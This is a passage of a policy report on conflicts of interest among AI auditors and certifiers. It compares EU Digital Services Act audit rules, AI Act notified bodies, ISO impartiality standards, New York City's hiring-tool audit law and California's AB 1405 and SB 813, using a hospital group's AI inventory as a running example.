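Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, thinks vendors may soon move into financial audits and other technology-related services. They could easily add AI verification to a bundle. DeepDelver says Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2 and eventually offered it for $6,000, with certification to another security standard and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if everything else had been free, the $6,000 would have covered the test at only $30 an hour.

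Suppose a vendor sells the hospital group a platform that finds the group's AI systems and drafts its policies, and promises a certificate from a partner firm within eight weeks. The platform finds only 90 of the group's 100 systems, and its dashboard soon shows all 90 as fully documented.

How the vendor charges affects how hard it looks for systems. If the hospital group pays per system, the vendor earns more by finding the other ten, though it may also pad the list with trivial features. If the group pays a fixed price for a certificate by a fixed date, every late discovery costs the vendor money and threatens the deadline. Using a separate certifier doesn't remove the vendor's incentive to avoid late discoveries, and a certifier that relies on the vendor for its next client may share that incentive.

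The hospital group could reasonably buy both services through one vendor on some terms and not on others:

| Term | Leaves the certifier free | Shapes the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of certifier | The group can change certifier and keep the platform | The certificate comes only from the vendor's partner |
| Fee | The certifier sets it and bills the group | The vendor sets it within a package |
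| Referrals | The certifier gets work from many sources and discloses any payments | One vendor supplies most of its clients |
| Evidence | The certifier can inspect the AI systems directly, free of charge | The certifier sees only the dashboard, or pays for access |
| Tests and results | The certifier writes them after studying the systems | The platform fills them in beforehand |
| Missing systems | The certifier searches records that the platform doesn't read | The certifier accepts the platform's list |
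| Timing | The certificate waits until the work is done | The vendor guarantees a date or a pass |

The search for missing systems would still be needed even if every contract term were fair. For example, a doctor may have installed a transcription app on her own phone without the hospital or the vendor knowing.

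## European rules for platform auditors and AI certifiers

The AICPA mostly lets an accounting firm judge whether its own ties to a compliance platform are acceptable. European Union law sets firmer limits on the auditors of the largest online platforms and on the bodies that certify some high-risk AI systems. International standards also limit firms that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for developing or using AI.

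### What a platform's auditor may not sell

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires yearly compliance audits of very large platforms and search engines. The European Commission designates these services, which have over 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that platforms commission and pay for these audits themselves. The audits cover AI because the act applies to recommender systems, which choose what users see, and to algorithms that moderate content or target adverts.

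In 2021, before the act became law, the Counter Extremism Project (2021), a nonprofit, called for a separation of auditing from consulting. It was concerned that firms would write favourable reports to protect their consulting contracts. The final law sets three conditions on the auditor's dealings with the platform, in Article 37(3), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints:

- The auditor must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
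- It must not have carried out DSA audits of the platform for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee must not depend on the result.

FTI Consulting carried out X's first audit from 17 March to 26 August 2024 (FTI Consulting, 2024). The rules therefore barred FTI from selling related services to X between March 2023 and August 2025. The waiting period after the audit stops a platform from promptly rewarding a lenient auditor with consulting work. The waiting periods in the US cybersecurity programmes apply only to advice given before an assessment.

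Twelve months is short enough, though, that a consultancy could help a platform design its risk assessment in early 2025 and audit the next version in spring 2026.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed audit rules, gives examples of non-audit services in its preamble. They include consulting on internal controls, assessing governance or software, training, building or maintaining systems, and testing the platform's compliance for internal purposes, including one-off tests.

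The examples don't include listing AI systems, but it would almost certainly count if the systems recommend content, moderate it or target adverts. An auditor has to examine how those systems contribute to the platform's risks, so a firm that had listed them would be relying on its own work. Listing the platform's payroll and recruitment tools would probably be allowed, because they have nothing to do with the audit.

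The ban covers services to any legal person connected to the platform, so YouTube's auditor can't avoid it by selling the advice to another Alphabet company. It applies to each firm that takes part in the audit, including subcontractors, but does not expressly cover their affiliates. Large accounting firms are networks of legally separate national firms, so if a network's Irish firm audits a platform while its US firm advises the platform's parent, only the general duty to avoid conflicts of interest may apply. The SEC's rule, by contrast, expressly covers affiliates.

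The Commission also says in the preamble that the ban should not exclude firms that have audited the platform's financial accounts. The companies' annual reports for 2024 name EY as the financial auditor of Meta and Alphabet, and Deloitte as that of Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn. EY also did the DSA audits of Facebook and YouTube, and Deloitte did LinkedIn's. A financial audit is not advice, so it creates little self-review threat. But a firm might worry about losing the financial audit too if its DSA report is harsh.

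A platform must check that an auditor is independent before hiring it. Each year's auditor must assess whether the platform followed Article 37 in the previous audit. If the same firm did that audit, its report must explain how it stayed objective. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) found that only two of the first 19 services, AliExpress and X, changed auditors for the second round. At the other 17, the auditor was reviewing its own earlier audit, including whether the platform had properly checked its independence. The Commission's rules create this self-review threat, and requiring an explanation is a weak safeguard against it.

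Auditors must attach a declaration of interests to their reports, along with any contracts related to the audit. They don't have to attach contracts for other work, so readers may not learn how much else the firm sells to the platform.

### What the first audits found

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 first-round audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), published in late 2024. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) reports that, among the social media platforms, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, while KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI, and Wikipedia hired the smaller firm Holistic AI. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) had already described the DSA's approach to independence as a "clear invitation" to the largest accounting firms.

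The second round of audits covered 23 services, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026). Temu and XNXX should also have joined that round but had not published audit reports by December 2025, according to KPMG.

Eighteen of the 19 services received a negative opinion in the first round, although auditors found that companies met more than 85% of the requirements on average, as Scott (2024) reports in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. Auditors checked the services against 178 obligations, and a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. The overall opinion therefore doesn't show whether a platform failed one obligation or 50.

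The auditors did report faults. For example, Facebook and Instagram had misreported how many accounts they suspended over illegal content, TikTok's terms did not clearly explain how users could change its recommendations, and Apple had been slow to remove apps that failed its verification process. Scott writes that all the companies agreed to fix the problems their audits found. So auditors paid by the platforms will report some faults, at least where a rule is specific and the remedy is fairly cheap.

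They were more lenient on the act's broadest duties, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to civic debate or public health. Albert found that most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process for doing so, but did not judge whether it had identified the right risks. Only FTI reached negative conclusions on these duties. It found, among other faults, that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and advertising affected those risks.

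Auditors reached no conclusion on the main risk duties for four platforms. The European Commission was investigating those platforms, and the auditors argued that it might hold evidence they had not seen. EY declined to reach conclusions on 14 provisions in all for Facebook. Holznagel objects that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip an obligation because it is under investigation. The Commission's rules do let an auditor explain why it could not reach a conclusion, but EY also wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. An open investigation should probably lead to more testing, because the same rules require tests where an auditor has reasonable doubts.

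With these refusals, the auditor avoids the risk that the Commission will contradict it, and the platform avoids a negative finding while it is under investigation. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended the practice, but FTI did not follow it.

X declined to implement FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the same industry group. BDO gave no conclusions on the obligations under investigation. Albert considers this a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The timing supports his view but does not prove why X switched. The ten-year limit does not address this problem, because platforms can still replace an auditor sooner.

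FTI was not always stricter than the Commission. It concluded that X gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires, although the Commission had already accused X of failing to provide it.

### Who decides what "timely" means

Holznagel's most useful criticism concerns the benchmarks behind the audit opinions. The DSA uses general words such as "timely" and "frequently", which someone has to define before an auditor can test compliance. Under its agreement with Meta, EY would not offer legal interpretations, and EY's report left Meta to define ambiguous terms. Facebook took "timely" to mean 72 hours for handling certain complaints, and "frequently" posting illegal content to mean at least seven violations in a year.

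Under the Commission's rules, auditors should base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor has reservations about, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Holznagel argues that auditors must still measure the platform against the law, since Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires them to assess compliance with the act.

Setting the benchmark, like compiling the inventory, determines what the auditor can find. Interpreting the law to judge a client is part of the audit, although an auditor might fear that proposing a stricter benchmark would count as advice. FTI, for example, used readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear, as the law requires.

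Scott writes that many of the large audit firms already had relationships with the platforms they audited, but he doesn't name any contracts or show that a firm broke the 12-month ban. The disclosure rules make it hard for outsiders to check either point.

### Certifiers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants and many medical devices that use AI. The provider, usually the developer, must show that a system meets these requirements before selling it. Some systems must also be checked by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to certify products.

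The European Commission's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, its competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, though they may use assessed systems that the body needs for its own operations. They also may not do anything that might conflict with their independent judgement, including consultancy.

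Article 31 is stricter than the DSA in one way, because its ban on design work covers high-risk systems in general and not only the client's. It is also vaguer, because it doesn't define consultancy or set a cooling-off period. It is therefore unclear whether a body that advised a developer in 2026 could certify that developer's product in 2029. The article doesn't mention fees either, although EU product-safety laws often forbid paying assessors according to their results.

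Under these rules, it would be risky for a notified body to compile a list of a developer's AI systems. When a notified body assesses a developer's quality management system under the act's own procedure, the application must list the AI systems that the quality management system covers. A body that had compiled this list would be examining its own work, which should be enough to disqualify it whether or not a regulator calls the work consultancy.

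Inventorying AI systems for a hospital group is a harder case because the group uses the systems and doesn't sell them. Suppose a notified body inventories the group's 100 systems, and the developer of one then asks the body to certify it. The body has no advisory contract with the developer, but it must also be independent of any operator with an economic interest in the system. The hospital group is an operator under the AI Act, and it is unclear from Article 31 whether using a system creates such an interest.

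### Most high-risk systems need no outside check

These limits matter only if a notified body takes part. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers to assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas of use that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including education, hiring, credit scoring and border control. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes some facial recognition, providers can assess their own systems without a notified body only if they have fully applied approved technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the product's own certification rules, which often require an outside check.

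Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the three steps of self-assessment. The provider verifies its own quality management, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the system's design and monitoring match the documentation. The provider could hire the same consultancy to write the documentation and then check it, because Article 31 covers only notified bodies.

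The EU limited certifiers' role at first because, according to the AI Act's preamble, they had little experience with AI outside product safety. The Commission can later require outside assessment in the other seven high-risk areas. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Even self-assessment is not yet mandatory, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

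Many older systems will also be exempt. A developer that lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline can keep selling that model without certification until it significantly changes the design. For example, a company that launches a recruitment tool for private employers in November 2027 could sell it for years without doing a self-assessment.

Somebody must first decide whether a system is high-risk. A developer may conclude that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk. It must document and register that decision, but no notified body has to approve it. An adviser that labels a system as low-risk in an inventory can therefore influence whether anybody assesses it. The assessment procedure for the hospital group's triage tool also depends on whether the tool is a medical device. If it is, the developer follows the medical device procedure, which may involve a notified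 body. If it isn't, the developer does the assessment itself.

### Certificates for AI management

A company that assesses its own systems may still want an outside certificate to show its customers. One option is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The certificate shows that the company has suitable processes for managing AI, but not that a particular system is safe or complies with the AI Act.

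Two other standards govern the certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1, last revised in 2015, applies to bodies that certify any kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for AI, including rules on auditors' competence and the time they spend on an audit. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, so the same impartiality rules apply.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body may not offer management system consultancy to anybody. The ban also covers the rest of the body's legal entity and any organisation it controls. This consultancy ban is stricter than the rule in the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme, where a firm can advise one contractor and assess another. A certification body also may not carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies.

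If a related firm has advised the client, the standard recognises a cooling-off period of at least two years before certification as a way to reduce the threat to impartiality. The same period applies to staff who advised the client and to a certification body that carried out the client's internal audits.

The standard defines consultancy as taking part in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system, for example by writing its procedures or giving specific advice. General information and training do not count. To certify its AI management, the hospital group needs an inventory of its AI systems. Making that inventory is part of setting up the management system, so a certification body should not do it. The case is less clear for a list that another firm made for an insurer, because the group may later use it in its management system.

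| Rule | Barred work | Period | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 37 | Non-audit services related to the audit | 12 months before the audit to 12 months after | Each firm in the audit, for work for the platform or companies connected to it |
| DSA, Article 37 | More DSA audits of the same platform | After ten consecutive years | The auditor, for the platform and companies connected to it |
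| AI Act, Article 31 | Design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI; conflicting consultancy | None stated | The notified body, its top managers and its assessment staff |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Management system consultancy | Permanent for the certification body; two years for related firms and staff | The certification body, its legal entity and organisations it controls, plus related firms and staff |
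| ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | Internal audits | Permanent for certified clients; two years before certifying a former internal audit client | The certification body, its legal entity and organisations it controls |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 also covers the referral deals common among compliance platforms, treating shared marketing and commissions for new clients as possible threats to impartiality. A certification body may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultancy. If a vendor sold the hospital group an inventory, draft policies and a guaranteed certificate from a partner firm, the partner would have problems under several of these provisions.

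These rules bind a certification body only if it seeks accreditation, in which a national accreditation body checks it against the standards. A firm without accreditation can still sell a certificate that mentions ISO/IEC 42001, even if it built the client's management system itself. Accredited and unaccredited certifiers may name the same standard on their certificates, so a customer has to check who accredited the certifier.

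## New York City and California: laws on who may audit AI

The international standards on impartiality bind an AI certifier only if it seeks accreditation, but some US lawmakers have written independence rules for AI auditors into law. Since July 2023, New York City's rules have applied to tools that employers use in hiring. California passed two broader laws in September 2026, whose main requirements start in 2028 and 2029.

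### Who counts as independent in New York City

Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how the tool treats candidates of different sexes, races and ethnic groups, for example by calculating the share of each group it selects. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

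The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines an independent auditor as somebody who can exercise objective and impartial judgement on everything within the scope of the audit. A person or firm can't audit a tool if it:

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- has an employment relationship during the audit with the tool's vendor, or with an employer that wants to use the tool
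- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either of them during the audit.

*10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) summarises this definition as full independence from both the employer and the tool. That seems too strong, because the definition doesn't mention advisory work. For example, a consultancy could earn $2 million a year advising a hospital group on recruitment without owning shares in the group or being its employee, and it is unclear whether the contract would count as a financial interest in the group. A firm that only inventoried the group's hiring tools would probably qualify as independent, since that doesn't involve using, developing or distributing them.

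The definition is stricter than the US cybersecurity programmes in one respect, because it permanently bars anyone who helped develop the tool from auditing it.

### The employer decides which tools count

The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision. Under the city's rule, an employer uses a tool this way if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets the score overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

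If the hospital group bases 40% of a job applicant's marks on a CV-scoring tool, 40% on an interview and 20% on references, the tool needs no audit because it doesn't outweigh the interview. If the weights were 41%, 39% and 20%, it would need one. Mufson and colleagues noted in 2023 that the definition appears to let employers skip the audit when a tool's output falls outside the listed uses. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it.

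For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's law. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no audit broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that its tool didn't count. Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios between groups above 0.8, and a ratio below that is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The researchers thought that employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools might also explain these favorable ratios, since an employer with a worse result has a reason to conclude that its tool is out of scope.

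In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review of the first two years of enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, covering July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). His staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

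Deciding which tools are in scope is much like compiling an inventory, and an adviser who helps an employer do it can influence what gets audited more than the auditor can. New York City's definition of independence doesn't seem to prevent that adviser from then auditing the tools that remain in scope. Even a perfect definition would do little for a job applicant whose employer had classified its CV-scoring tool as a minor aid, because the law would not require an audit of that tool.

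Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells clients to expect a more aggressive department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. That would help with employers who post nothing, but inspectors would still need internal records to see how much weight employers give a tool's score.

### California's rule against auditing one's own work

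New York City's law helped create a market for AI auditors, including Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). California's AB 1405 regulates such auditors. The governor signed it on 9 September 2026, and it became chapter 178 of that year's laws. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the final text.

California's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law.

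A registered auditor may not conduct a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Payment for the audit doesn't by itself count as such a tie. A separate clause bars any audit that would require the auditor to evaluate its own work, which includes any "system, process, control, assessment, or other subject matter" that it had a material part in designing, developing, implementing or operating for the audited organisation.

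The own-work clause has no end date, whereas the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules let an adviser assess its client three years after the advice ends, even if the client still relies on that advice. A consultancy that designed the hospital group's error monitoring in 2026 couldn't audit that monitoring in California in 2030 if the group still used the same design. If another firm had replaced the design, the consultancy could audit the new monitoring, subject to the general rule on ties.

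The law defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, and doesn't mention affiliates. A firm's sister company could therefore design a control that the firm later audits. The general rule might still prevent this, but someone would have to judge whether the relationship impairs independence. US public-company audit rules avoid the need for that judgment by treating an accounting firm's affiliates as part of the firm.

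### Is an AI inventory the auditor's own work?

Suppose a consultancy lists 90 of a hospital group's 100 AI systems in 2028. In 2029 it registers as an auditor and offers to check the group's compliance with a state law on AI in healthcare.

There is a good case that the clause on the auditor's "own work" rules this out. The word "including" suggests that the items after it are only examples. An inventory is plainly work, and it involves judgement because somebody has to decide which tools count as AI, what each one is for and often how risky it is. A list with risk ratings looks very much like an "assessment". If the consultancy also runs the discovery software every month, it arguably "operated" a process for the group.

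The opposite case depends on the words around that list. The clause applies only if the audit "requires" the auditor to evaluate its own work, and an audit of the controls on one triage tool can reach a conclusion without anyone judging the inventory. The verbs also fit software and controls better than inventories, which people usually compile rather than implement or operate. Lawmakers could easily have named inventories, since state law already requires an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, but this point is fairly weak because a list of examples doesn't need to be complete.

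The result probably depends on the scope of the audit. If the hospital group claims that its controls cover all its AI systems, the auditor can't confirm this without checking whether the inventory is complete, so the clause should exclude the consultancy. If the audit covers only the triage tool, the clause probably allows it.

A consultancy and its client could therefore avoid the clause by agreeing to take the inventory as given, so the clause would bar the consultancy from a thorough audit but not a superficial one. The audit report must describe anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence. But if the agreed scope leaves out whether the inventory is complete, the report may not need to mention the ten missing systems.

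The law lets the Government Operations Agency adopt further independence standards and regulations. The agency could settle the question by barring auditors from conducting any covered audit whose scope or sample comes from an inventory they made.

### How the rules changed before the law passed

The Senate substantially changed the independence rules in AB 1405 on 25 August 2026, a few days before the bill passed.

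| | Draft of July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing one's own work | No separate rule | Barred, with no end date |
| Financial ties | Only payment for the audit allowed | Barred if they would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Auditor previously employed by the client | No audit for 12 months | The firm can't assign a person who had a material role in the subject of the audit within the past 12 months |
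| Auditor taking a job with the client | Barred for 12 months after the audit | Barred only while taking part in the audit |
| Accountants | Same rules as other auditors | Can follow their profession's rules |
| Start date | January 2027 | January 2029 |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) says that the 12-month rules in the draft were meant to prevent collusion. The rules applied to the auditor, which could be a whole firm. If "employed" included hiring a firm as a consultant, the draft would have barred every recent adviser from the audit for a year, whatever the advice was about. The ban on other financial interests might also have excluded a firm with a current advisory contract. But a firm that designed a control could still have audited it 13 months later.

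The final law is stricter than the draft about old work but more lenient about recent payments. If a hospital group pays a consultancy $2 million a year for advice unrelated to the audit, the final law bars the consultancy from doing the audit only if someone concludes that the money would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

The 12-month staffing rule in the final law applies only to former employees of the audited company. If the hospital group's head of AI governance joins an audit firm in March 2029, the firm can't assign her to audit that governance until March 2030. The rule wouldn't apply to an outside consultant who advised the group and then joined the firm, because she was never the group's employee. The own-work clause might not apply either, because the audit firm didn't do the consulting work.

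An auditor's staff may not seek or accept a job with the client while they take part in the audit. They could start negotiating the day after the report is finished, so the rule gives weaker protection against auditors who hope the client will hire them.

### Accountants follow their own code

Accountants licensed in California must still register, but the law treats them as meeting all of its independence standards for attestation or assurance work if they follow the state's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code and attestation standards. The own-work clause therefore doesn't apply to them directly.

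Suppose an accounting firm and a specialist AI consultancy each make an inventory for a different hospital group, and each then wants to audit compliance across all of that group's systems. The consultancy is banned from doing the audit. The accounting firm may well decline too, but it would decide for itself whether its safeguards were good enough.

There are reasons to treat accountants differently, since they can lose a licence they need for their other work and other accountants review their files. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups had asked for something similar. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), they wrote that independence and binding professional standards matter perhaps even more than whether an auditor is a third party.

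The exemption could cover a large share of the market, because the biggest accounting firms did most of the EU's first audits of online platforms. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

### An audit report that includes advice

For each fault, the audit report must describe the technical, operational or governance measures that the auditor decides would reasonably address it, "if appropriate". This requirement is in tension with the own-work clause. The auditor might find in 2029 that nobody reads the triage tool's error log, and propose that a senior nurse review it weekly and escalate any error rate above 2%. In the 2030 audit, it would be checking whether its own proposal works.

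The law doesn't specify whether describing a measure amounts to having "materially designed" it. The legislature can't have meant every recommendation to count, because an auditor that complied with the reporting rule could then never audit the same firm again. The answer presumably depends on how detailed the recommendation is. "Somebody should review the log" is part of a finding, but a recommendation that sets a threshold, names a reviewer and lays out an escalation procedure contains most of a control.

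FedRAMP lets its assessors suggest improvements to a cloud provider. AB 1405 goes further by making suggestions part of the report, though the phrase "if appropriate" gives an auditor some discretion to leave them out. Kalkar and colleagues propose a clearer separation, in which the verifier would describe the problem and the evidence that would show it had been fixed. In the triage example, the auditor could ask for three months of records showing that staff had reviewed and acted on errors, and leave the hospital group to decide how to achieve that.

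### Complaints and the public registry

Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and an auditor is barred from punishing employees who report it. These rules could expose misdescribed services, because employees know what work they did. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own, but the agency can remove an auditor from the registry, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general.

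The registry won't work as a register of conflicts of interest. Auditors must submit a description of their services, their procedures, any accreditations and the laws they audit against, but they don't have to list their clients or the other services they sell them. The audit report goes to the audited organisation and doesn't have to disclose the auditor's other services either. A patient who looked up the hospital group's auditor would find its procedures but not its advisory contract with the group.

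Registration may also be expensive. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees alone covered this and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, though the state may cover part of the cost from its general budget. High fees would push out small firms and leave clients with fewer auditors to choose from.

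### SB 813 and official recognition for verifiers

SB 813 (chapter 179 of 2026), California's companion law, sets out how the state will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an IVO:

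- has staff with enough technical expertise, and can assess an AI system's risks and explain its methods
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, so that financial relationships don't affect its judgement
- has no operational or management dependence on the party it assesses or on that party's affiliates.

An IVO may charge the assessed company a reasonable market rate, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. AB 1405 does not explicitly ban contingent fees, though its general rule on ties would probably prevent them.

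SB 813 doesn't ban advisory work, so an IVO could sell the hospital group an inventory, policies and monitoring software, and then assess the group, if the agency accepted how it managed the conflict. The agency must set up procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation that consider conflicts that impair independence. The IVO must also report each year on changes to its governance policies or funding that bear on its independence. The state would learn about some conflicts this way, but the law lets the agency decide what to do about them.

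AB 1405 and SB 813 may leave a gap. AB 1405's own-work clause applies only to audits of compliance with state law, while an IVO can also assess risks that no law covers. For example, if an IVO helps a developer design tests for dangerous capabilities and then assesses whether those tests are adequate, only SB 813's more flexible conflict rules would apply, unless the assessment is a compliance audit. IVOs can also gain their status about a year before AB 1405 takes effect.

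SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an independent verification organization. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The 2025 version would have given certified companies a legal presumption against liability. That would have given companies a strong reason to look for a lenient verifier, so dropping the presumption probably helped keep verifiers independent.

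### Illinois, Ohio and Congress

Kalkar and colleagues survey IVO legislation up to October 2026, including other US measures that address verifiers' independence.

| Measure | Status | Who needs verification | Check on the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Nobody | State designation; must manage conflicts and refuse contingent fees |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large developers of the most advanced AI, every year | Must be competent and financially independent of the developer |
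| Ohio HB 628 | Bill introduced in December 2025 | Nobody | Voluntary state licence, which requires independence from the AI industry |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large developers of the most advanced AI, every six months | Federal licence through the Commerce Department |

Illinois is the only one of the four that has made verification compulsory, and its audit reports are more open about conflicts than California's. Each report must list the people involved in the audit, disclose any conflicts of interest they have and describe how the auditor manages conflicts, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The attorney general can see the full report, but the public gets only a high-level summary, which may not mention conflicts. Illinois also has a problem with advice similar to California's, because the report must include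 any recommendations for improving the developer's compliance processes.

Ohio's condition seems the strictest, since it covers the whole AI industry and not only the client. A firm that advises one AI developer might be unable to verify another. The condition would be harder to apply to firms that advise AI users such as hospitals, because it isn't obvious when a hospital's adviser belongs to the AI industry. The bill would let the state withdraw a licence from a firm that loses its independence.

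A verifier that works nationally could face several of these tests at once. The trade group TechNet has warned of a growing patchwork of state rules on verification standards in general, and the patchwork could extend to conflict-of-interest rules. For example, a firm that designed a developer's testing process might count as financially independent in Illinois once its contract had ended, but California's own-work clause would still stop it from auditing that process.

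### Should verifiers be able to sell advice at all?

Kalkar and colleagues propose that IVOs should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They base this rule on the ban on certain non-audit services in US financial audit, reasoning that such work can be more lucrative than the audit and can compromise it. Their rule is broader than California's own-work clause because it would cover advice on matters outside the audit. If making an inventory counted as advisory work, the rule would also avoid the question of whether an inventory is a "system" or an "assessment". However, the proposal doesn't mention inventories, and it gives no cooling-off period, so it is unclear when a former adviser could become a verifier.

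The software industry mainly objects to having state-recognised verifiers at all. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and EY, wrote to SB 813's author in August that the scheme was premature because California had no general requirement for private companies to have AI audits. It also complained that the bill didn't require IVOs to have a minimum level of experience, be accredited or prove that their methods worked. In the letter, the group neither opposed nor supported a ban on advisory work.

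The Alliance wanted California to rely on international accreditation. That could lead to a stricter rule than the one Kalkar and colleagues propose, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from providing management system consultancy to anyone. The Alliance also favored impact assessments that companies carry out on their own AI systems, which would involve no independence rule.

The Chamber of Commerce objected mostly to an earlier version of SB 813. That version would have created a seven-member commission to set AI standards, and the Chamber doubted that seven people could know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The legislature removed the commission in late August. In its letter on AB 1405, the Chamber described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent". If few firms can audit AI, that is a more serious problem for a ban on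 advice, because the ban would exclude some of them.

The effect of separating verification from advice depends on the client. A hospital group can hire one firm for advice and another for verification, and each firm can do the opposite job for a different hospital. But only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and Kalkar and colleagues note that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with those companies' staff and contractors. A specialist firm with five possible clients would have to choose between advising and verifying for each one. If no law required audits, advice might pay better, and the best firms could choose to advise.

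This supports pairing a ban with steady demand for verification, as Illinois has done for the largest developers, more than it supports letting one firm both verify and advise. A verifier that depends on advisory income has more to lose from a harsh report.

A company could still choose its own verifier under either a ban on advice or California's two laws. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator may face this pressure even if it sells the company only the evaluation.

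## Evaluators inside AI companies

The new state laws let AI companies choose their own verifiers, and in 2026 two leading companies began giving desks and laptops to some of the verifiers they use. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

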